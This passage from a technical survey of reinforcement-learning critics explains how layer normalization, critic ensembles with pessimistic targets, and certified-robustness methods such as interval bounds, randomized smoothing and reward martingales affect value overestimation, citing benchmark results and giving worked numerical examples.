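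leaving aside any constant the output layer adds. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, derived this bound, though they state it as ‖w‖, which is correct only if ψ has length 1 (as in Hussing and colleagues' unit-length features). With 256 units, the score can't exceed 16 times the length of w, even for torques unlike any in the data.

A bounded output can still change very quickly. In a layer with two units whose activations are x and 0, normalization produces 1 and −1 for any positive x, and −1 and 1 for any negative x, so the outputs jump at x = 0. Implementations usually add a small number such as 0.00001 to the variance, which turns the jump into a slope of about 158, even though the outputs stay between −1 and 1. The bound also isn't fixed in advance, because training can increase the norm of w.

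Ball and colleagues illustrate the effect by fitting networks with and without normalization to points in a circle of radius 0.5, each labelled with its distance from the centre. Outside the circle, the ordinary network's output grew without limit, while the normalized network's output stayed bounded. But the true distance also keeps growing outside the circle, so a bounded prediction isn't necessarily more accurate.

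The RLPD algorithm learns online, draws half of each training batch from older records and uses a large ensemble of critics. The clearest test of normalization used a simulated hand that had to spin a pen, open a door or move a ball, with only 22 human demonstrations. Without layer normalization, the agent made no progress on any of the three tasks. With it, RLPD beat the best earlier results, even though those used the full dataset of 500 recorded runs.

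### A comparison with purpose-built corrections

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, compared such methods on a larger scale. Each of their agents combined SAC with at most one method from each of three groups:

- corrections for overestimation: the lower of two critics' scores, or one of two schemes that adjust the amount of pessimism during training
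- general network methods: layer normalization, spectral normalization or weight decay, which shrinks the weights
- methods that keep a network able to learn: periodic resets, a different activation function or a different optimizer

This made 64 designs. Nauman and colleagues ran each on 14 tasks, with ten seeds at both 2 and 16 updates per simulator step, for a total of almost 18,000 training runs. Half of the tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, which mostly involves locomotion, and half from MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects. To measure overestimation, they subtracted the average return of five simulated rollouts from the critic's value estimate.

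Layer normalization and spectral normalization reduced overestimation more than any of the three methods designed to reduce it. Resets were also very effective. Adding one of those three methods to an agent that already used a general method often lowered its performance. Taking the lower of two value estimates helped on locomotion tasks but significantly lowered performance on MetaWorld.

No method was best on every task. Layer normalization was essential for making a simulated dog trot and run, but did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalization worked best with 16 updates per step. Lower overestimation was associated with higher returns on both benchmarks, except on the dog tasks, where returns were more closely related to the size of the critic's gradients. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation predicts returns well only once an agent has overcome more basic learning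 problems.

The comparison is strong evidence about ordinary online training, but it doesn't test whether a strong optimizer could exploit the critic's errors. The measurements cover only actions that SAC's own actor chose, after new data could have corrected the critic's estimates. They are also interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the results, while an optimizer exploiting errors would seek out the extremes.

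### Newer normalized critics

More recent designs normalize more of the network. SimbaV2, a 2025 critic described in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rescales its feature vectors to length 1 throughout the network and does the same to its weight vectors after every update. It also replaces the single score with probabilities over a fixed set of possible returns. The average return under those probabilities stays within the range of the set, however the weights change. But a matrix whose weight vectors all have length 1 can still have a norm above 1, such as 16 when it has 256 vectors that all point the same way.

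The choice of normalization method may matter less than using one at all. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied policies that learn a correction to an existing controller. On a peg-insertion task, an agent with an unnormalized critic failed almost entirely. Layer normalization and unit-length features both worked well, with little difference between them. The unnormalized critic failed at every correction limit tested, from 0.05 to 0.4. Keeping the actor close to the existing controller was therefore not enough, which suggests that normalization does more than limit the critic's scores for distant actions.

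Normalization can also introduce errors. *Batch normalization* rescales each unit by its mean and spread over a batch, so during training an action's score depends on the other inputs in the batch. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that using these batch statistics to score the actor's own actions made the critic's errors larger and more variable. The paper attributes this to the difference between the actor's actions and those in the replay buffer. One remedy it tested was to mix actions from the replay buffer into the batch.

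### Errors that are broad and smooth

Suppose the true value is constant around a correctly scored action and the critic's Lipschitz constant is 10. The critic can then be wrong by at most 0.1 points at a distance of 0.01 from that action, but by up to 20 points at a distance of 2. The limit therefore rules out tall, narrow spikes, which are mainly a problem for agents that search thoroughly. It still permits broad slopes, the systematic errors that an actor like DDPG's finds most easily.

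A smooth critic has fewer regions with separate errors, which lowers the expected error of the highest score among many. This helps little when a single error covers most of the search set. Bounding the critic's output doesn't rule out overestimation either, because a critic that can give a good gait its true value of 200 can also give 200 to a lunge that ends in a fall.

Normalization nevertheless works well in online learning, because it keeps the critic's value estimates finite while new data corrects them. Ball and colleagues stress that RLPD isn't an offline method, and their runs on prior data alone confirmed this.

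## Ensemble disagreement and pessimistic critics

Even a normalized critic can overrate a whole region of actions, and its score alone doesn't reveal the error. Training several critics from different random starting weights may reveal it. Their scores should be similar where the data determine the value and may differ elsewhere, so an algorithm can treat the spread as uncertainty and lower the value estimate where the spread is larger. This protects the actor only if the critics make different mistakes.

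### The lower of two scores

The idea comes from double Q-learning, in which one estimate picks an action and another scores it. If their errors are independent, the second estimate doesn't tend to overrate the action the first one picks. Fujimoto and colleagues tried two versions of this in actor-critic training. One used a slowly updated copy of the critic as the second estimate, but the copy stayed too similar to the critic because the actor changes slowly. The other trained two actors and two critics, and each critic's target used the other critic's score. This reduced overestimation but didn't eliminate it. The critics learned from the same replay buffer and from each other, so their errors were correlated, and the second critic sometimes scored an action even higher than the first did.

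Their solution, *clipped double Q-learning*, uses the lower score:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

Suppose the reward is 2.5 and the actor's next action is a lunge that the critics score at 200 and 170. The target uses the lower score, so it is 2.5 + 0.99 × 170 = 170.8. If the second critic had scored the lunge at 230, the target would have used 200. The second critic can lower the target but never raise it. If the lunge is really worth 50, the target of 170.8 is 119 points too high because both critics overrate the lunge.

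### Larger ensembles

The lower of two scores equals their average minus half the gap between them, and half the gap is their standard deviation. Clipping is therefore a special case, with two members and β = 1, of the general formula

score(s, a) = mean(s, a) − β · std(s, a).

Taking the lowest of N scores has a similar effect. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) points out that the lowest of N normally distributed scores lies, on average, a predictable number of standard deviations below the mean. That number is 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 3.04 for 500, so pessimism grows slowly with the size of the ensemble.

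REDQ, the algorithm in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021), separates the amount of pessimism from the number of critics. It trains N critics, picks M of them at random for each update, and uses the lowest of those M scores in a target for all N. REDQ makes many updates per simulator step, which speeds up learning but increases overestimation. According to *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), training ten critics and picking random pairs of them reduced this bias but required considerable computation.

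An and colleagues applied the idea to offline learning. Their method, SAC-N, trains SAC with N critics and uses the lowest of the N value estimates both in the targets and when updating the actor. They tested it on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. On Hopper data from a mediocre policy, ordinary SAC with two critics scored 0.8, and SAC-N with 500 critics scored 100.3. Across 18 datasets, the average rose from 16.2 with SAC to 84.5 with SAC-N. CQL, which directly lowers the value estimates of unfamiliar actions, averaged 73.7. Five critics or fewer were enough for datasets that contained an agent's whole replay buffer, but some Hopper datasets required 200 to 500.

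### A model of shared errors

A simple model shows how much an ensemble can help against a strong search. Suppose that

- all candidates have the same true value,
- each member's error at each candidate is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ,
- errors at different candidates are independent, and
- the errors of any two members at the same candidate have correlation ρ.

Member i's error can then be written as

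σ(√ρ · z + √(1 − ρ) · uᵢ),

where z is common to all members and uᵢ belongs to member i alone. Averaging m members shrinks the individual part but leaves the common part as it was, so the averaged error has standard deviation

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

With many members this approaches σ√ρ. For ρ = 0.25, the winner among 10,000 candidates is overrated by the following amounts on average:

| Members | Winner's expected error |
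|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85σ |
| 2 | 3.04σ |
| 10 | 2.20σ |
| 100 | 1.95σ |
| No limit | 1.93σ |

Subtracting the disagreement doesn't improve the choice in this model. With many ensemble members, the spread is close to σ√(1 − ρ) at every candidate, or 0.87σ for ρ = 0.25, so a penalty with β = 2 lowers every score by about 1.73σ. This removes most of the winner's overestimate, but the same candidate still wins. With few members, the measured spread varies between candidates, but this variation is unrelated to the error of the average, so it only adds noise to the ranking.

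### Disagreement on unfamiliar actions

Unlike in the model, the size of the errors varies in real ensembles, which is useful. Training moves all members' estimates toward the targets at recorded actions but doesn't directly make them agree elsewhere. An and colleagues trained ten critics on HalfCheetah data and compared their scores for random actions and for actions from the policy that produced the data. The critics disagreed more about the random actions throughout training. Larger ensembles also widened the gap between the penalties on the two kinds of action.

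Suppose the model's σ is 1 for familiar actions and 5 for unfamiliar ones, with 100 candidates of each kind, many members and ρ = 0.25. Without a penalty, the best-scoring familiar action is overrated by about 1.25 points and the best-scoring unfamiliar one by 6.27, so the search usually picks an unfamiliar action. With β = 2, the penalty is about 1.73 for familiar actions and 8.66 for unfamiliar ones, so the search usually picks a familiar action.

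In general, the best-scoring of n candidates with errors of size σ ends up with a score that exceeds its true value by about

σ(cₙ√ρ − β√(1 − ρ)),

where cₙ is the winner's expected error in standard deviations, such as 2.51 for 100 candidates. Large errors stop being an advantage once β exceeds cₙ√(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The required β therefore depends on both the search and the correlation:

| Correlation ρ | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
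|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.45 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| 0.9 | 7.52 | 11.6 |

However, ρ can't be inferred from the ensemble's spread. A spread of 1 point could come from errors of about 1.2 points with a correlation of 0.25 or from errors of about 3.2 points with a correlation of 0.9. Telling these cases apart requires true values. The critic in the MolmoAct2 experiment, where best-of-4 failed badly, used β = 0.5. In this model, that is enough for four candidates only if ρ is below about 0.19.

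Ensemble members can also agree in some directions and disagree in others. Suppose two critics give a recorded action the same score, but their slopes with respect to left knee and right ankle torque are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Raising the ankle torque by 0.5 raises one score by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, while raising the knee torque by 0.5 raises both scores by 1.5, so the critics still agree. The average slope is (3, 0), so an actor that follows it changes only the knee torque and incurs no penalty for disagreement.

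An and colleagues found that SAC-N performed worse when its critics' slopes were more closely aligned. They also proved that if scores are linear near a recorded action, critics with closely aligned slopes disagree little about changing that action in at least one direction. Their second algorithm, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a term to the critics' loss that penalizes cosine similarity between each pair of slopes at recorded actions. EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics on Hopper and averaged 85.2 over the 18 datasets, slightly more than SAC-N. A thousand EDAC updates took 30.8 seconds, compared with 44.1 for SAC with 500 critics and 21.4 for ordinary SAC. On a pen-spinning task for a simulated hand, with only 5,000 recorded steps, SAC-N scored 9.5, imitation 25.8 and EDAC 52.1.

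EDAC partly creates the disagreement it uses as a sign of uncertainty. If the data clearly show that more knee torque helps, accurate critics should agree on that slope, but EDAC's extra term discourages that agreement. The term therefore acts partly as a general penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The penalty is not strict, since both EDAC and SAC-N chose actions from a wider range of distances from the data than CQL did.

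### Why critics agree on wrong scores

The members of a typical ensemble share their data, architecture and training method and differ only in their random initial weights, which can't make up for missing data. If the records cover knee torques only up to 0.5, and the true value rises over that range but falls beyond it, all the critics may extrapolate the rise and overestimate the value of a torque of 1. ReLU networks make this more likely because they become linear far from the data.

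Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that ensemble disagreement wasn't always enough to keep a policy safe. They sometimes needed an extra term that lowers the value estimates of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded actions. They needed it when the data came only from experts, and so contained no examples of what bad actions lead to, and for robots such as Hopper and Walker2d, where small deviations can have large consequences.

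Bootstrapping also makes critics agree more. REDQ, SAC-N and EDAC train all their critics on the same target. If that target is 20 points too high, every critic learns the same error, and the better they fit the target, the less they disagree. The alternative is to train each critic on an independent target, computed from its own estimate of the next state's value. The critics' different estimates of future value then remain different as they spread back to earlier actions.

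### Shared and independent targets

Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that shared pessimistic targets can even raise value estimates. They used the neural tangent kernel to compare two ways to evaluate a fixed policy with very wide networks. One gives all critics the same targets and subtracts the critics' standard deviation from each target. The other trains each critic separately and subtracts the standard deviation only at the end.

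The difference arises because an update that lowers one action's score can raise another's. Suppose the critics' standard deviations at two next actions are 1 and 3, and the second action affects the first one's score with a weight of −0.5. With shared targets, the total penalty on the first action is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, which is a bonus. With independent targets, each critic's own deviation passes through these weights before the algorithm computes the standard deviation, so the penalty can't be negative and never becomes a bonus.

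Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether this can happen outside the theory by simulating 1,000 small datasets with linear critics. After they excluded cases where the values might diverge, shared targets gave at least one action a bonus in 221 of the remaining runs.

Independent targets guarantee only that the final score is no higher than the ensemble's average, which can still exceed the true value if the critics share an error.

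The practical difference was large on the *antmaze* tasks, where a four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze from records of running along other routes. It earns a reward only near the goal. MSG, Ghasemipour and colleagues' algorithm with independent targets, beat IQL, one of the best earlier methods:

| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
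| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

With shared targets, the algorithm failed completely at both ensemble sizes, although this version differs from the one with independent targets by only two lines of code. MSG subtracted four or eight standard deviations, far more than clipping does. In the correlated-error model, β = 8 is enough against 10,000 candidates for correlations up to about 0.81.

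On simpler tasks such as Hopper and Walker2d, four critics with a shared minimum did as well as MSG. With 64 critics, the shared minimum did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance didn't change. An and colleagues got good results on the same robots with hundreds of critics sharing a target, so sharing a target doesn't always hurt performance.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles that need less compute. Critics that shared all but their last layer trained about eight times as fast as 64 separate networks but failed in the mazes with most settings. One likely reason is that critics with shared layers also share errors. The compute needed for separate networks remains a drawback, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble for stable performance.

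### Uncertainty-based critics from 2026

In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) add a disagreement penalty to clipping. Their target uses the lowest critic score minus α standard deviations of the critics' scores. With two critics, the lowest score is already the mean minus one standard deviation, so setting α = 0.2 raises β, the number of standard deviations subtracted from the mean, from 1 to 1.2.

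On six simulated robots with five seeds each, this setting improved average returns by 18.5 percent over TD3 and 18.8 percent over SAC. These figures use each run's best score, so they don't reflect any later decline. Nearly all of the gain over TD3 came from HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, where plain TD3's results varied widely between runs. On Ant, the average rose from 3,800 to 6,400 and the standard deviation fell from 4,100 to 520. The extra penalty may therefore have helped mainly by preventing failed runs.

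In offline tests, the best setting improved on TD3+BC by 11.8 percent with random data, 4.3 percent with medium-quality data and 6.5 percent with expert data. Soffair and Katz also found that their method reduced the critics' disagreement, which they interpret as support for its design. But the critics all learn from the same target, so they could agree more closely without being more accurate.

*CARE-VI* adds a third critic to check the choice of the first two. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, use it to build better training targets in several steps:

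1. The algorithm samples several possible next actions and ranks them by the first two critics' average score minus a multiple of their disagreement.
2. It keeps only a few top candidates when their lead is large compared with the disagreement, and more when the ranking is uncertain.
3. It picks one of these with the help of the third critic, and values it at the third critic's score or the first two critics' average, whichever is lower.
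4. It moves the ordinary target part of the way toward this value, by a smaller amount when the critics disagree.

Zou and colleagues prove a bound on how much step 3 can overestimate the chosen action. They assume that each critic's error consists of a bias of at most b and a random part with roughly normal tails of scale ν. With 95 percent confidence, the errors at all the candidates are then at most b + zν. The multiplier z is about 3.8 for 10 candidates and 5.3 for 10,000, so searching a thousand times as many candidates raises the bound by only about 1.5ν. But a robust critic needs a limit on its systematic error, and the proof assumes that limit, b, rather than establishing it.

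Disagreement between the first two critics can't reveal an error they share, so the paper's algorithm adds a minimum uncertainty of 0.05 in the second step, when it decides how many candidates to keep. This value passed every check in a simulation with artificial normal noise, including noise common to both critics, but those checks don't show that 0.05 covers the errors of trained critics. In another simulation, valuing actions with the separate critic kept the bias near zero, but that simulation placed the separate critic's error at a different action from the other critics' errors. In the full algorithm, all three critics learn from the same targets and replay buffer, so their errors may coincide.

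In robot tests, CARE-VI had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and TD3's successor TD7) and four robots. On Walker2d with TD3, it raised the return from 4,677 to 5,522. Some other margins were small, such as 8,512 against 8,487 for the next-best method on Ant with TD7. Each result used only three seeds. Removing any one main component reduced returns by 4 to 5 percent on average.

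Özalp (2026) argues in *Stochastic Actor-Critic* against penalizing disagreement in online learning, because critics disagree about the unfamiliar actions that a robot should explore. The algorithm, STAC, instead trains one critic to predict the mean and standard deviation of its targets. It then subtracts β times the standard deviation, which measures noise in the targets rather than a lack of data.

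STAC beat a version with two such critics and clipping on eight of nine tasks, and had the best result of all the tested algorithms on four, including Walker2d. The comparison favours STAC somewhat, because Özalp chose its β and dropout settings separately for each task based on final performance, and the other algorithms used no dropout. (Dropout randomly switches off some units during training.) Offline, the method's main weakness would be that the same network predicts the noise for unfamiliar actions, where its predictions are unreliable.

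### The cost of pessimism

Too much pessimism can make an agent avoid good actions. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, try to illustrate this with a familiar action worth 1 and an unfamiliar one worth 2. The critic scores them at 1.01 and 2.10, with penalties of 0.01 and 0.50. They conclude that the familiar action wins, but the penalized scores are 1.00 and 1.60, so the better action still wins. Reversing the order would take a penalty above 1.10 on the unfamiliar action. The concern is still valid, because an agent that avoids an action gets no new data about it, so the uncertainty behind the penalty may never shrink.

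The right amount of pessimism varies greatly between tasks. These are some of STAC's final scores at different settings:

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,132 | 2,643 | 3,364 |
| Walker2d | 4,299 | 5,842 | 5,539 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 13,385 | 7,603 |
| LunarLander | 266 | 157 | −78 |

Özalp compared the critic's scores with actual returns and found that higher β led to underestimation. On HalfCheetah and LunarLander, the underestimation coincided with poor performance. Özalp calls β the method's main bottleneck because so far it can only be set by trying several values.

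Clipping can also cause problems when the actor is small. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, cut SAC's actor to as little as 1 percent of its usual number of weights and left the critics unchanged. Small actors are useful on robots because they respond faster, but in these tests they earned lower returns, varied their actions less and received lower scores from their critics. A full-sized actor also performed worse when it learned from data the small actors had collected, which suggests that poor exploration was part of the problem.

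Using the average of the two critics' scores, or even the higher score, instead of the lower one restored much of the lost performance. On one hopping task, a small actor trained this way beat a full-sized actor trained on the lower score. The change helped less when the agents learned from camera images.

Mastikhina and colleagues attribute the weak exploration largely to underestimation, but their evidence is indirect. They compared the critics' scores with those of the full-sized agent, not with actual returns, and a worse policy should have lower scores even if its critics are accurate. Layer normalization and several other changes to the critics also raised the scores but barely improved performance, so underestimation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

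## What certified robustness does and does not guarantee

Ensemble disagreement is evidence about a critic's errors but not proof, so a long enough search may find an input where the ensemble agrees on a wrong value. A *certificate* is a proved bound on a network's output over a whole set of inputs, so no search within that set can find an exception. However, most certificates in reinforcement learning only limit how much a score or a choice can change when the input changes slightly, and a score can meet that limit while being far too high.

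### Bounding a network layer by layer

Take a tiny critic with one input, a torque a between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

Q(a) = 2 relu(a) − relu(2a − 1).

Its score is 0 for negative torques, rises to 1 at a = 0.5 and stays there. *Interval bound propagation* finds limits on the score by passing a range of inputs through the layers:

1. The first unit's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1.
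2. The second unit's input, 2a − 1, lies between −3 and 1, so its output also lies between 0 and 1.
3. The score is therefore at most 2 × 1 − 0 = 2 and at least 2 × 0 − 1 = −1.

These limits are valid but loose, since the true maximum is 1. The upper limit combines the first unit's output at a = 1 with the second unit's output at a = 0.5 or below, and no single torque produces both. In a deep network, this gap grows from layer to layer.

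*Linear bounds* are tighter because they preserve the dependence on a. Over this range, relu(a) is at most (a + 1)/2, and relu(2a − 1) is at least (2a − 1)/4. Substituting these lines gives Q(a) ≤ a/2 + 1.25, which is at most 1.75. A steeper lower line, (2a − 1)/2, is also valid and lowers the bound to 1.5.

*Branch-and-bound* closes the remaining gap by splitting the torque range at 0.5. Up to 0.5, the second unit is off, and the score is 2 relu(a), which is at most 1. Above 0.5, both units are on, and the score is 2a − (2a − 1) = 1. The maximum is exactly 1. Interval bounds alone would need many more pieces in the upper half, because they still give a limit of 1 + 2w on a piece of width w.

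The number of cases limits how far this scales. Each unit that could be either on or off may double that number, so a critic with two layers of 256 units has up to 2⁵¹² cases. CAQL's critics were so small because its exact maximization faced the same growth. Splitting the inputs instead isn't much better, since halving each of the walker's 23 state and action inputs once makes 8.4 million boxes. Verifiers skip most cases because they stop splitting a branch once its bound is good enough, but exact bounding is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

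Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how the best tools work. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, tightens them by gradient ascent, and then branches. Its developers report that a new way of discarding parts of a branch cut total running time by more than half when they verified networks that certify a control system's stability. The competition capped the combined time limits for each benchmark at six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes per question for a benchmark with 100 questions. An actor-critic algorithm updates its critic thousands of times in that period, and every update invalidates the old certificate. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still name scalability and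 speed as what the competition compares.

### Averaging over noise

*Randomized smoothing* only needs to run the network, so it also works for large ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied it to agents that compare a short list of actions. Their method adds random noise Δ to the state many times and averages the critic's scores:

Q̃(s, a) = E[Q(s + Δ, a)],

where each component of Δ has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A small change to s shifts the cloud of noisy states only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the average can't change much, however steep the original network is. If all scores lie between V_min and V_max, the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed score is at most about 0.8(V_max − V_min)/σ. For scores between 0 and 100 and σ = 0.1, that is about 800 points per unit.

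Wu and colleagues then derive a *certified radius*, a distance within which no change to the state can alter the choice of action. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two highest smoothed scores, rescaled so that V_min becomes 0 and V_max becomes 1. The radius is

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores of 90 and 10 give a radius of 1.28σ, scores of 60 and 50 give 0.13σ, and scores of 51 and 50 give only 0.013σ. More noise raises the first factor, but it also blurs different situations together, which brings the two scores closer.

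This certificate has two limitations that bound propagation avoids. It applies to the smoothed critic, so the agent has to act on averaged scores and may play worse. It also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the algorithm estimates the averages from samples. With 10,000 samples on the same scale, the standard formula gives a margin of about 1.2 points on each score at 95 percent confidence, so the algorithm can't certify any radius for scores of 51 and 50.

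Smoothing over actions instead of states would mostly remove overrated spikes much narrower than the noise, but it would barely change the score of an overrated region wider than the noise.

### Choosing actions under noisy observations

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses linear bounds to choose actions when sensors are unreliable. Its method, CARRL, assumes that each component of the true state lies within a known distance ε of its observed value. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's score over all those possible states and takes the action with the highest lower bound. If action x scores between 170 and 200 across the possible states and action y between 180 and 185, CARRL picks y. It also certifies that, in every possible state, y's score is at most 200 − 180 = 20 points below the best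 action's.

In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, an attack that changed each observed number by 0.075 cut the average reward from 200 to 105. CARRL restored it to 200 with ε set to 0.1. The critic had two layers and four units, and computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds. In a second task, which used a larger critic, a vehicle had to avoid a pedestrian, and CARRL reduced collisions both under attacks and under random noise. Tighter bounds, which take longer to compute, led to the same action more than 99 percent of the time when ε was below 0.1.

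When ε was set too high, the vehicle drove away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Loose bounds were one cause. In one example, the lowest score Everett and colleagues found by sampling was 0.3, while the certified lower bound was 0.16. They also suggest that the cautious actions led the vehicle into situations unlike its training data, where the critic was unreliable. CARRL's analysis assumes that training has already produced the optimal value function, so the certificate does not cover errors in the critic.

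### Training for certificates

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, built the bounds into training. For agents that play Atari games, they added a penalty whenever a small change to the screen could make another action score higher than the current best. They then measured the share of actions that no attack could alter by changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range:

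| Game | Certified actions | Reward, no attack | Reward under attack | Ordinary agent, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,235 | 1,308 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 | – |

An action without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable. The bounds certified none of the ordinary agent's actions, and in Pong an attack reduced its score from 21 to −21, the worst possible. Another version of the Pong agent, trained against simulated attacks instead of bounds, also had no certified actions, yet it kept its perfect score under attack. In RoadRunner, the attack did no damage even though fewer than half of the actions had certificates.

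Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much value an attack can destroy. It is the largest change in action probabilities that the attack can cause, multiplied by

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward).

With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no discounted return can exceed 100 times that reward. The limit is therefore uninformative unless the attack changes action probabilities by less than about 1 percent. In Pong, certifying every action on every frame did guarantee the total reward, but Zhang and colleagues thought a "certified reward" was impossible for most tasks because the environments are too complex.

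### Certifying the total reward

A year later, Wu and colleagues certified total rewards by running the game. They derived three kinds of lower bound on a policy's total reward when an attacker can shift every observation by up to ε, and tested nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a highway-driving simulation.

The first bound comes from smoothing the total reward of a run as a function of all the changes to its observations. Over H steps, these changes have a combined length of up to ε√H, so the bound on the average reward falls by 0.8ε√H/σ times the range of possible rewards. With 400 steps, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, it falls by 1.6 times the whole range, which puts it below the lowest possible reward and makes it uninformative.

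The second bound uses percentiles and is much tighter. The median reward under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile of the rewards with random noise alone, namely

Φ(−ε√H/σ).

With the same numbers, this is the 2.3rd percentile. If 97.7 percent of the noisy runs win the game, at least half of the runs under attack will win. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) proves a reward bound of the same type for attacks with a limited total size.

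The third bound requires a deterministic game. At each state, the algorithm uses the certified radii to find which actions an attack of size ε could trigger. It tries all of them, continues from each resulting state, and takes the lowest total reward across branches. In Freeway, this bound often equalled the reward under an actual attack, so in those cases no higher bound would have been valid. In Pong, the method could certify a reward only with little smoothing and against weak attacks. The radii there rose and fell as the ball moved back and forth.

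These three bounds concern real rewards, because the algorithm plays the real game. They certify what one finished policy will earn under small disturbances, but they don't make the critic's scores more accurate. A policy that plays badly gets a low bound.

### Stable scores and correct scores

Suppose a critic scores one action 10 and every other action 0 in every state. Its certified radius is unlimited, because no change to the state can alter its scores or which action scores highest. If that action is really worth 0, its score is 10 points too high, and a certificate of stability can't detect the error. An accurate critic can also have a small certified radius. Suppose the true value falls from 200 to 40 when a robot's torso tilts slightly further, because the robot can no longer recover. An exactly correct critic's score must change sharply there, so it is stable only under tiny changes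 to the state, and training the critic to be steadier would make it less accurate.

CARRL can therefore certify a bad choice. Suppose a lunge is worth 50, but the critic scores it between 195 and 205 in every state the robot might be in. A good stride is worth 190 and scores between 180 and 200. CARRL picks the lunge because its lowest score is 195 and the stride's is 180, and certifies that the lunge's score is at most 10 points below the best. But the lunge is worth 140 points less than the stride. Choosing the highest lower bound still selects for high scores, and it favors errors that are the same in all nearby states over errors that vary.

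Certificates usually cover a much smaller set of inputs than an actor searches, because an actor isn't confined to small changes. The Atari certificates allow a change of 1/255 per pixel, which a person could hardly see, and they assume that an attacker makes the change while the policy stays fixed.

One could extend the set to the whole range of torques, since bound propagation works on any box of inputs. Suppose it proves that no action in some state scores above 210. To limit overestimation, one would also need a lower bound on the true values. If the worst action leads to a fall and has a true value near zero, the network could still overestimate it by about 210 points without contradicting the proof. Bounds on a network's slopes can certify that a reward model's score always rises with a feature people are known to want, but no such simple fact determines the return of a lunge.

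Stability can still make a critic more useful. To attack a robot's observations, Zhang and colleagues trained a new critic on runs of the finished policy and penalized changes in its score within a small distance of each recorded action. On Walker2d, an attack guided by this critic cut an ordinary agent's average reward from 4,620 to 914, while one guided by the agent's own critic left it at 4,589. The comparison is uneven because the agent's own critic scored only states, not actions, but Zhang and colleagues also report that the stability penalty made the attack stronger. To guide an attacker to actions that really are bad, a critic must correctly predict which changes to an action lower its value, at least near the data.

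### Certificates that compare with the true return

Bounding the error itself requires a link between the score and what happens in the environment, which the Bellman equation provides. Fujimoto and colleagues' formula for accumulated errors implies that a critic can't overestimate the policy's return if no score exceeds its target. This condition has to hold in every state the policy can reach, and the targets have to be averaged over the true next states. A small training loss on recorded data doesn't establish either requirement.

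Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, certify such a condition for a finished policy whose observations contain random noise. They train a separate network h that gives each state a number. For a lower bound on the total reward, h must satisfy

h(s) ≤ r + E[h(s′)]

in every state where the run continues, and must not exceed some number K when the run ends. Applying the inequality again and again gives

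h(s₀) ≤ E[r₀ + h(s₁)] ≤ E[r₀ + r₁ + h(s₂)] ≤ … ≤ E[total reward] + K.

The expected total reward from s₀ is therefore at least h(s₀) − K. If h is 150 at the start and never above 5 at the end, the policy earns at least 145 on average. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound. Zhi and colleagues call these functions *reward martingales*, after martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value equals the present one. The functions also give an upper limit on the probability that a single run's reward falls far outside the bounds.

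A network that satisfies the inequality only on average would prove nothing, so the method alternates between training and checking:

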